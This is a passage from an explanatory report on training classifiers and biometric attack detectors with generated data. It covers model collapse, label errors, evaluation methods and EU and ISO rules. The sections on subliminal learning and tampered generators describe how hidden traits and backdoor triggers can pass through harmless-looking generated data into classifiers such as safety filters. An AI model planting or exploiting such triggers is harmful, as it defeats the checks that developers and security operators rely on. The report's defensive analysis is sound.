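The three results are compatible because their setups differ. Shumailov and colleagues discard most or all of the real data and repeat the process many times, Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeat it but keep all the data, and Dohmatob and colleagues mix once and let the data set grow without limit. They also define collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's FID doubled over five generations and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because quality had fallen,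 while Gerstgrasser's team said collapse had been avoided because quality had stopped falling.

Schaeffer, who also worked on Gerstgrasser's paper, expects language models trained on the whole web to lose some rare cases but not to fail catastrophically. *Position* argues that the number of generations before only one outcome remains grows in proportion to the size of the data set, so web-scale models could go through trillions of generations first. Developers of specialised classifiers often have only a few hundred examples of the class that matters, so their models could reach that point much sooner.

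### Five generations of generated irises

Most collapse studies measure the generator, but Yadav and Ross also measured classifiers trained on its output. They trained an iris generator on real photographs, then retrained it from scratch for each later generation, up to the fifth, using only pictures from the generation before. They trained each classifier to detect fake irises using real photographs plus the pictures from one generation.

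The table gives FID (lower is closer to real) and the change in the true detection rate, at a 1% false detection rate, relative to using first-generation pictures. In the last column, the training data contained no cosmetic lenses, so the lenses were an unseen attack.

| Generation | FID | VGG-19 | D-NetPAD | D-NetPAD, lenses unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.71 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 20.36 | +0.23 | +0.18 | +1.28 |
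| 3 | 31.64 | +2.11 | +3.42 | +0.88 |
| 4 | 49.25 | −2.21 | −1.43 | −6.17 |
| 5 | 80.74 | −4.69 | −3.02 | −10.19 |

Image quality fell in every generation, yet both detectors did best with the third. Yadav and Ross conclude that generated data help most in the early generations. The peak may have occurred because mild degradation made the images more varied, as random distortions do in ordinary training. It could also be chance, since the paper reports no repeated runs and the same detectors' results varied by much more than three points in the main experiments. The decline in the last two generations is more believable, because it appears in all three columns and is largest for the unseen attack.

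The absolute detection rates are less reliable than these changes because Yadav and Ross's text and tables conflict, as described earlier. Adding 3.42 points to the text's 98.73% would exceed 100%, so the changes on LivDet-2020 only make sense with the table's lower figure. If so, the third generation helped D-NetPAD considerably more than the first, which added only 0.73 points to the result with real pictures alone. With fifth-generation pictures, both detectors would be about two points worse than with no generated pictures.

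The real photographs in every training set probably kept the damage small. A developer who follows this design can also stop the decline by going back to an earlier generator, if they have kept it and test each new generator on real attacks.

### When the count stays right but the content changes

Counting the examples of a rare class may not reveal a loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained generators on small pictures of clothing, 80% T-shirts and 20% bags. Each of six rounds used 72 real pictures and 56 from the previous generator. The researchers counted the bags using a fixed classifier that took no part in the training. They also counted typical bags, those that the classifier scored at least as high as the median real bag.

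One version of the experiment added noise to the generator's internal description of each picture before the generator drew it. After six rounds, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original value. Without the noise, that share fell to 82%. In each round, the noise turned some typical bags into odd ones and pushed some T-shirts over the boundary into the bag class, so the total labelled as bags held up while typical bags became rarer.

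More real data reduced the risk. With noise, the share of typical bags ended below half its original value in 35% of runs with 72 real pictures per round and in 8% of runs with 112. The experiment covers only one pair of classes, and the noise is artificial, but a developer who rebalances a data set by counting labels could see the same decline.

### Wrong labels

A T-shirt that ends up in the bag class is also a labelling error. Such errors arise when a generator produces something other than what the developer asked for, like the aircraft with the wrong number of engines, or when the classifier that labels the output is wrong.

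The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, the correct label is by far the most common for every kind of picture, and a classifier with enough data can learn it. Errors concentrated on one kind of picture are much worse. Suppose a training set has ten real pictures of glass eyes, all correctly labelled as attacks, and a generator adds 40 more, with 30 of them labelled bona fide. Then 60% of the glass eyes have the wrong label, and a classifier that fits the data well will accept glass eyes. If glass eyes are rare in the training set, these 30 errors barely change the overall label error rate.

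Passing labels from one model to the next can concentrate errors in this way. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. They trained each later version on the same X-rays, but with only the previous version's reports as labels. Even though the images were real, the reports deteriorated, and by the fourth generation fewer than 1% were distinct. The detection rate for pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, fell from 83% to nearly zero, and the rate of reports that wrongly gave reassurance about a serious finding rose from 13% to 40%.

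The figures for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, contradict each other. In one passage its detection falls from 82% to 30%, while in another the final model reports it in 95% of all images. The experiment is also a worst case, because no generation after the first learned from a human report. A hospital whose doctors correct even some of the drafts would fare better.

### Which patients lose out

He and colleagues repeated the process with generated X-rays. Over four generations, the share of men in the pictures rose from 53% to 70%, and the patients' ages narrowed towards middle age. Consolidation and pneumonia became much rarer, while more common findings, such as an enlarged heart, held steady. Adding more generated pictures did not stop the skew, but mixing in real ones reduced it, and larger shares of real data reduced it more.

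He and colleagues also trained classifiers on X-rays. Training on 5,000 generated images instead of 5,000 real ones lowered the AUC by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 for both fractures and pleural effusion. Adding 4,000 generated images to 1,000 real ones brought no consistent improvement. They warn that a classifier trained on fourth-generation images would work less well for women, young adults and the elderly. This is plausible, but they infer it from the make-up of the images, since these comparisons do not break down the errors by patient group.

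Generated data can also narrow such gaps, as it did in Ktena and colleagues' study. A likely reason for the opposite results is that Ktena's team could choose the proportions of men and women, while the X-ray generators in the collapse experiment reproduced the proportions they had learned. Balanced proportions are still not enough if the generated pictures of one group are less varied or less accurate, as with the bags, so a developer has to compare error rates for each group on real patients.

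### Hidden transfer through harmless data

A generator's output can change a model trained on it even when every example looks correct. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a language model that is instructed to be obsessed with cats but only continues number sequences. A second model, fine-tuned on these numbers, sometimes picks up the obsession and responds with enthusiasm for cats when asked about its favourite animal.

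Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a simple digit classifier. They trained a network, the teacher, to recognise handwritten digits, and gave it three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning and were ignored in training. They then trained a second network, the student, to copy only those three outputs, using only pictures of random noise. When the student started from the same random settings as the teacher, it could then recognise more than half of real handwritten digits, although its training had included no digits or labels. A student that started from different random settings did not acquire this ability.

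A little algebra explains why the shared start matters. Suppose that training moved the teacher's settings by a small step t. On any input, its output then differs from the untrained student's by about Jt, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each setting. One step of training towards the teacher's output moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJt. To see whether this is in the teacher's direction, multiply it by t:

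t · (JᵀJt) = |Jt|²

A square is never negative, so the student moves either towards the teacher or at right angles to it, whatever the input. The argument fails if the student's initial settings differ from the teacher's, because its J then differs too.

This condition rules out most cases in this field. An image generator and a detector of fake irises, for example, have different designs and share no starting point. The classifier most at risk is probably a safety filter fine-tuned from the same language model that wrote its training examples. It is unknown whether this has ever weakened a filter. The 2026 paper attributes the effect in language models to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added numbers. That would not explain the effect in the digit classifier, which did not use LoRA.

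Where the effect does occur, reading the examples is unlikely to reveal it, because their meaning gives no sign of the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also finds that the transfer spreads between related traits, for instance from one favourite colour to others. A developer who tests a filter only for the generator's exact trait might therefore miss a related one. Starting the filter from a model unrelated to the generator removes the known condition for the transfer.

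### Tampered generators

The errors described so far can happen by accident, but someone who controls a generator, or the data it learns from, could cause them on purpose. Many developers download generators from strangers, which exposes them to this kind of attack. Shumailov and colleagues mention such attacks, known as data poisoning, as a related problem with a different cause.

A tampered generator might leave out one kind of attack or give it the wrong label. Tests on real examples of that attack would expose this, if the developer has any. A hidden trigger is harder to find. The generator could put a faint mark on some of its bona fide examples, so that the classifier learns to accept whatever carries the mark. Real test data don't contain the mark, so the classifier's measured error stays normal until an attacker uses it. The classifier has learned the same kind of shortcut as with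 the security labels, but here someone chose the trace deliberately.

A developer can lower the risk by using a generator of known origin and recording which examples came from it. The developer can then retrain the classifier without the suspect examples and compare the two versions' decisions on unusual inputs. Using several independent generators also limits the influence of any one, although a trigger may need only a small share of the training set to work.

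## How can one tell whether the mixture has made a system safer?

A higher score on a test set is weak evidence that generated data have made a system safer. The test attacks may be easier to detect than real ones, the generator may have learned from the test pictures, or the new detector may have trained for longer. A good test rules out all of these explanations, but most of the experiments described so far ruled out only some.

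### Choosing the test data

The test data should all be real, meaning from genuine users or from attacks like those the system will face. A cloned voice is a real attack in this sense. Generated stand-ins make a poor test because they tend to be typical of their class and therefore easy, like the textbook injuries described earlier. They also carry the same trace as the generated training data, so a detector that had learned only that trace could get an excellent score.

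The generator must not have learned from the test set either, because its output would then pass information about the test pictures to the detector. As one precaution, Yadav and Ross made their generated training pictures of eyes from a collection that they did not use to test detectors. Their generator largely preserves the identity of the eye it redraws, as they confirmed with commercial iris recognition software. If a test subject's eye had been among the source pictures, the detectors would have trained on a version of that eye.

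A developer therefore has to split the data by person and by physical fake before training the generator, so that photographs of the same contact lens, for example, never appear in both the training and test sets. Test images can also leak through the generator's own training data. Yadav and Ross give conflicting accounts of those data, so this may have happened in their study. A developer who downloads a generator may be unable to find out what it was trained on, in which case the safest test set consists of pictures taken after the generator's release.

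Some kinds of attack and some sensors should also be absent from all the training data, including the generator's. A random split puts pictures from the same printer and camera in both the training and test sets, so it mostly measures how well the detector recognises familiar attacks. Manasa and colleagues avoided this by testing detectors on nylon masks, which were new to all of them. To test a mixture this way, a developer would remove one kind of attack or one camera from both the detector's and the generator's training data, train detectors with and without generated data, and test them on what was removed. Doing this for each of four kinds of attack and three cameras, with five random starts for each detector, takes 70 training runs.

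Researchers can easily change the camera and the attack together by accident. In the nylon collection, genuine users and people with masks over their faces filmed themselves with a phone's front camera. When the mask was on the back of the head, an assistant filmed it with the rear camera. Errors on the rear-camera pictures may reflect the camera as well as the position of the mask.

### Comparing like with like

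A network's starting values and the order of its training pictures are random, so two training runs on the same data produce different detectors. Suppose, for illustration, that the detection rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The difference between one run with generated data and one without then has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Averaging five runs of each reduces this to about 3 points.

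In Yadav and Ross's experiments, generated data raised one detector's detection rate on LivDet-2020 from 75.73% to 83.20%. This gain of 7.47 points could be mostly luck if their detectors varied as much as in the example, but nobody can tell without repeated runs. Training the generator also involves randomness, so some of the repeats should include retraining it.

Repeated training does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test data. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023), the standard on biometric presentation attack detection, the uncertainty for each kind of attack depends on how many fakes and how many people the test includes. Extra pictures of the same fakes reduce it much less. Manasa and colleagues took five frames from each video of one or two seconds, so their attack pictures provide less evidence about nylon masks in general than one might expect from their number. A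 developer can account for this by resampling whole masks or people, instead of single pictures, when calculating a confidence interval.

Training time needs to be equal as well. Adding the generated pictures to Yadav and Ross's smaller training set makes each pass through the data about eight times as long, and they do not report correcting for this. A fair comparison gives both detectors the same maximum number of updates and keeps the version of each that does best on real validation data.

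The baseline should reflect what the same effort could have achieved without a generator. Manasa and colleagues recorded 100 genuine users and their masks in three months. A team that expects to spend three months building a generator could ask what a similar recording campaign would add to its training set. Several baselines are useful because each allows a different comparison.

| Baseline to compare with the mixture | What the comparison measures |
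|---|---|
| Real data with ordinary distortions and balanced classes | The generator's benefit over simpler methods |
| Real data plus the pictures used to train the generator | The generator's benefit over its own source material |
| Real data plus new recordings of equal cost | Whether the generator was the better investment |

Geng and colleagues used the second baseline for aircraft photographs, and the apparent advantage of generated images disappeared. A developer using a large pretrained generator can rarely include all of its source material, but may be able to retrieve the relevant part.

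### Training on generated data and testing on real data

Researchers often judge a generator by training a classifier on its output alone and testing that classifier on real data. If the classifier does nearly as well as one trained on real data, the generated examples contain most of the information needed to separate the classes, and most of their labels are right. The test suits a developer who wants to avoid training on real data, for instance to protect privacy.

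How well a classifier performs when trained on generated data alone is a poor guide to what the same data will do in a mixture. In Vela and Pellicer's network-traffic experiments, generated data did well alone on only one of the three datasets, and that was the only one where mixing it with real data did harm.

The test does not measure what generated examples add to the real ones. A generator that copied its training pictures would do very well on it but contribute nothing new. The test also can't detect a shortcut that arises only when real and generated data occur together, as happened with the security labels.

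### Separate scores for each kind of attack

A detector's average detection rate can rise while the system becomes less safe. Suppose a detector trained on real data catches 95% of attacks of each of nine kinds, but only 40% of attacks with glass eyes. If all ten kinds are equally common in the test, its average is 89.5%. Adding generated pictures of the other nine kinds to the training data raises their detection rates to 98% but lowers the rate for glass eyes to 30%. The average rises to 91.2%, but an attacker with a glass eye now succeeds 70% of the time instead of 60%.

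ISO/IEC define an error rate that would show this change. It is the share of attacks the detector misses, counting only the kind of attack that succeeds most often within a given attack potential. Attack potential covers the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. In the example, the error rate rises from 60% to 70%. The limit on attack potential matters because some weaknesses are hard to exploit. If a guard would notice anyone holding up a glass eye, the detector with the higher average may be the better choice for that gate.

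### Results at the threshold used in service

A detector can perform well at one threshold and badly at a slightly stricter one. One detector had the lowest equal error rate on nylon masks worn by people, and its rate was 6.66% when mannequins wore the masks. It wrongly rejected 4.82% of genuine users when the threshold let through 10% of the mannequin attacks, but 29.49% when the threshold let through only 5%.

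These figures are again averages over the detector's four versions. At the stricter threshold, the standard deviation was 40.7 points. A spread this large would result if three versions rejected fewer than one genuine user in ten and the fourth rejected nearly all of them. An operator would install only one version, and its rejection rate could be far from the average.

Published detection rates at a false detection rate of exactly 1% usually come from a threshold chosen on the test data, which is impossible in service. A new camera may shift all the scores, so that a threshold meant to flag 1% of genuine users flags 5%. Generated training data can also shift the scores. A good report therefore gives both error rates at a threshold fixed in advance, and also compares the detectors at the same false detection rate. If only the results at the fixed threshold improve, moving the old detector's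 threshold might have been enough.

### A million checks a day

The practical value of a gain on a test set can vary greatly with how rare attacks are. A network of border gates that makes a million checks a day, with one attack in every 10,000 checks, would see 100 attacks and 999,900 genuine users a day. The table applies the detection rates of 75.73% and 83.20% from Yadav and Ross's experiment to this example, both at a false detection rate of 1%.

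| Per day | Without generated data | With generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 76 | 83 |
| Attacks missed | 24 | 17 |
| Genuine users flagged | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are attacks | 0.75% | 0.83% |

The new detector catches about seven more attacks a day and misses 31% fewer. Little changes for the staff, because more than 99% of the people flagged are still genuine. If checking each person takes two minutes, the staff need about 336 hours a day with either detector.

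The operator could use the improvement to reduce false alarms instead. On the same test set, the detector trained without generated data caught 88.30% of attacks when it flagged 5% of genuine users. With generated data, it caught 88.66% while flagging only 2%. At the imaginary gates, that would mean about 20,000 wrongly flagged users a day instead of 50,000. The benefit looks much larger when measured this way, although the two detectors are the same.

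If only one check in a million were an attack, the gates would still flag about 10,000 genuine users a day at the 1% setting, but the new detector would catch only one more attack every two weeks. These calculations assume that attackers use the same mix of lenses and prints as the test set and keep using it after the new detector is installed.

### Attackers who adapt

Test sets usually contain attacks made without knowing how a particular detector will respond, whereas attackers at a gate can find out what works and try again. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker needs about six attempts on average to get past a detector that catches 83.20% of attacks, and about four if it catches 75.73%. In practice, an attacker who finds a lens that works can keep using it or sell it to others, and that lens may succeed far more often than the average.

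ISO/IEC treat any error rate above zero for a kind of attack as proof only that the attack can succeed. Another tester might succeed more often, especially after practising with the material. When assessing security, they consider it reasonable to assume that the attacker always uses the best possible fakes.

In an adaptive test, skilled testers have a fixed amount of time and money to defeat the detector. They try different materials, printers and lighting, then keep and improve what works. The standard includes a section on this kind of repeated testing to find effective fakes. The results should include how much effort each successful attack took, since a fake that takes an afternoon to make is more worrying than one that takes a year.

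Testers then need to make new copies of their best fake and measure its success rate again. If they try 20 recipes 20 times each, and each has a true success rate of 10%, at least one will more likely than not succeed in 25% or more of its trials. Without new trials, the testers would report this luck as a weakness of the detector.

The old and new detectors each need their own adaptive test, with the same budget for both. Attacks designed against the old detector may fail against the new one only because nobody has adjusted them. ISO/IEC warn that different laboratories may not get the same error rates, so the same testers should attack both detectors, preferably without knowing which one was trained on generated data.

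Adaptive testing is especially useful for mixtures because the generator may have left weaknesses in the detector that a fixed test set doesn't cover. The developer could also use the generator to look for them, by making thousands of variations and selecting those the detector accepts as genuine. Someone would still have to print or build these fakes and show them to a camera, because a weakness found in the digital version may not appear in the physical one. For computed perturbations, adaptive testing means using an attack designed for the particular defence, in addition to AutoAttack. For safety filters, it means testing by people who can respond to each refusal.

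### What ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires

The standard requires evaluators to describe the system and its settings, state which attacks they test, and say whether the attackers are impostors, who want to pass as somebody else, or concealers, who want to avoid being recognised. For the separate error rates, evaluators count fakes made by the same method as one kind, even if they imitate different people.

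The standard also defines a separate rate for how often the system gives no response to genuine users. This matters when comparing detectors, because a gate could have a low false detection rate and still keep genuine users out by not responding to them.

ISO/IEC note that stored pictures are often not enough for such a test, because many systems have extra sensors and even a small software change can make earlier measurements useless. A laboratory that makes new fakes for the test also avoids most problems with leakage, since those fakes can't have been in the generator's training data.

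The standard covers testing and reporting, and sets no rules for mixing real and generated training data. A buyer who wants to know the mixing ratio has to ask the developer. The standard also covers only attacks at the sensor, not images injected directly into the data stream. ISO has registered a project for a standard on testing detectors of biometric deepfakes, but the project is still at an early stage.

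### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest technical rules to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10*, in the consolidated version of July 2026, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must consider the data's origin, preparation, possible biases and gaps. The data must also suit the place and setting in which the system will operate.

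Article 10 does not mention generated data. It allows developers to meet the quality criteria with a combination of data sets, so they could argue that generated examples fill a gap in the real ones. A regulator could reply that a poor imitation of a rare group does not make the data representative. The article sets no mixing ratio and does not require real test data, although a test set made only of generated attacks would be hard to defend as representative.

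The new Article 4a, which covers the use of sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, does mention generated data. According to *Article 10 data and data governance*, an unofficial guide, developers may use sensitive data for this purpose only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The rule treats generated data as a possible replacement for sensitive records and does not address the effects of mixing the two.

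The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. In the instructions for use, developers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it, but the article sets no minimum detection rate or threshold. Where appropriate, they must also protect the system against adversarial examples and against tampering with training data or pretrained components. A downloaded generator might count as a pretrained component, but the article does not mention generators.

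Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the act in July, partly because technical standards were late. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III of the act and 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product laws in Annex I. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Annex III includes biometrics and Annex I includes medical devices. Whether a particular voice login or border gate is high-risk depends on the act's definitions.

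The later dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are unfinished. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Developers may therefore have to work out whether retraining a detector on a new mixture counts as such a change.

### Guidance for medical devices

British guidance addresses mixtures more directly. PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (2025), written with the medicines regulator MHRA, includes generated data used to enlarge real datasets. It covers data from simulations and from generators trained on real records, for use in training, tuning and testing. It focuses on tables of patient data for predicting risk or supporting clinical decisions, so it is less directly useful to a developer who wants to add generated scans.

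The PHG Foundation advises that generated data raise particular issues in applications to regulators, especially when the data make up a substantial part of the evidence. It describes the guidance as a first step. The MHRA has also examined such data in a trial programme for medical AI, and the *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* includes a case study with Philips on how to generate, assess and validate them.
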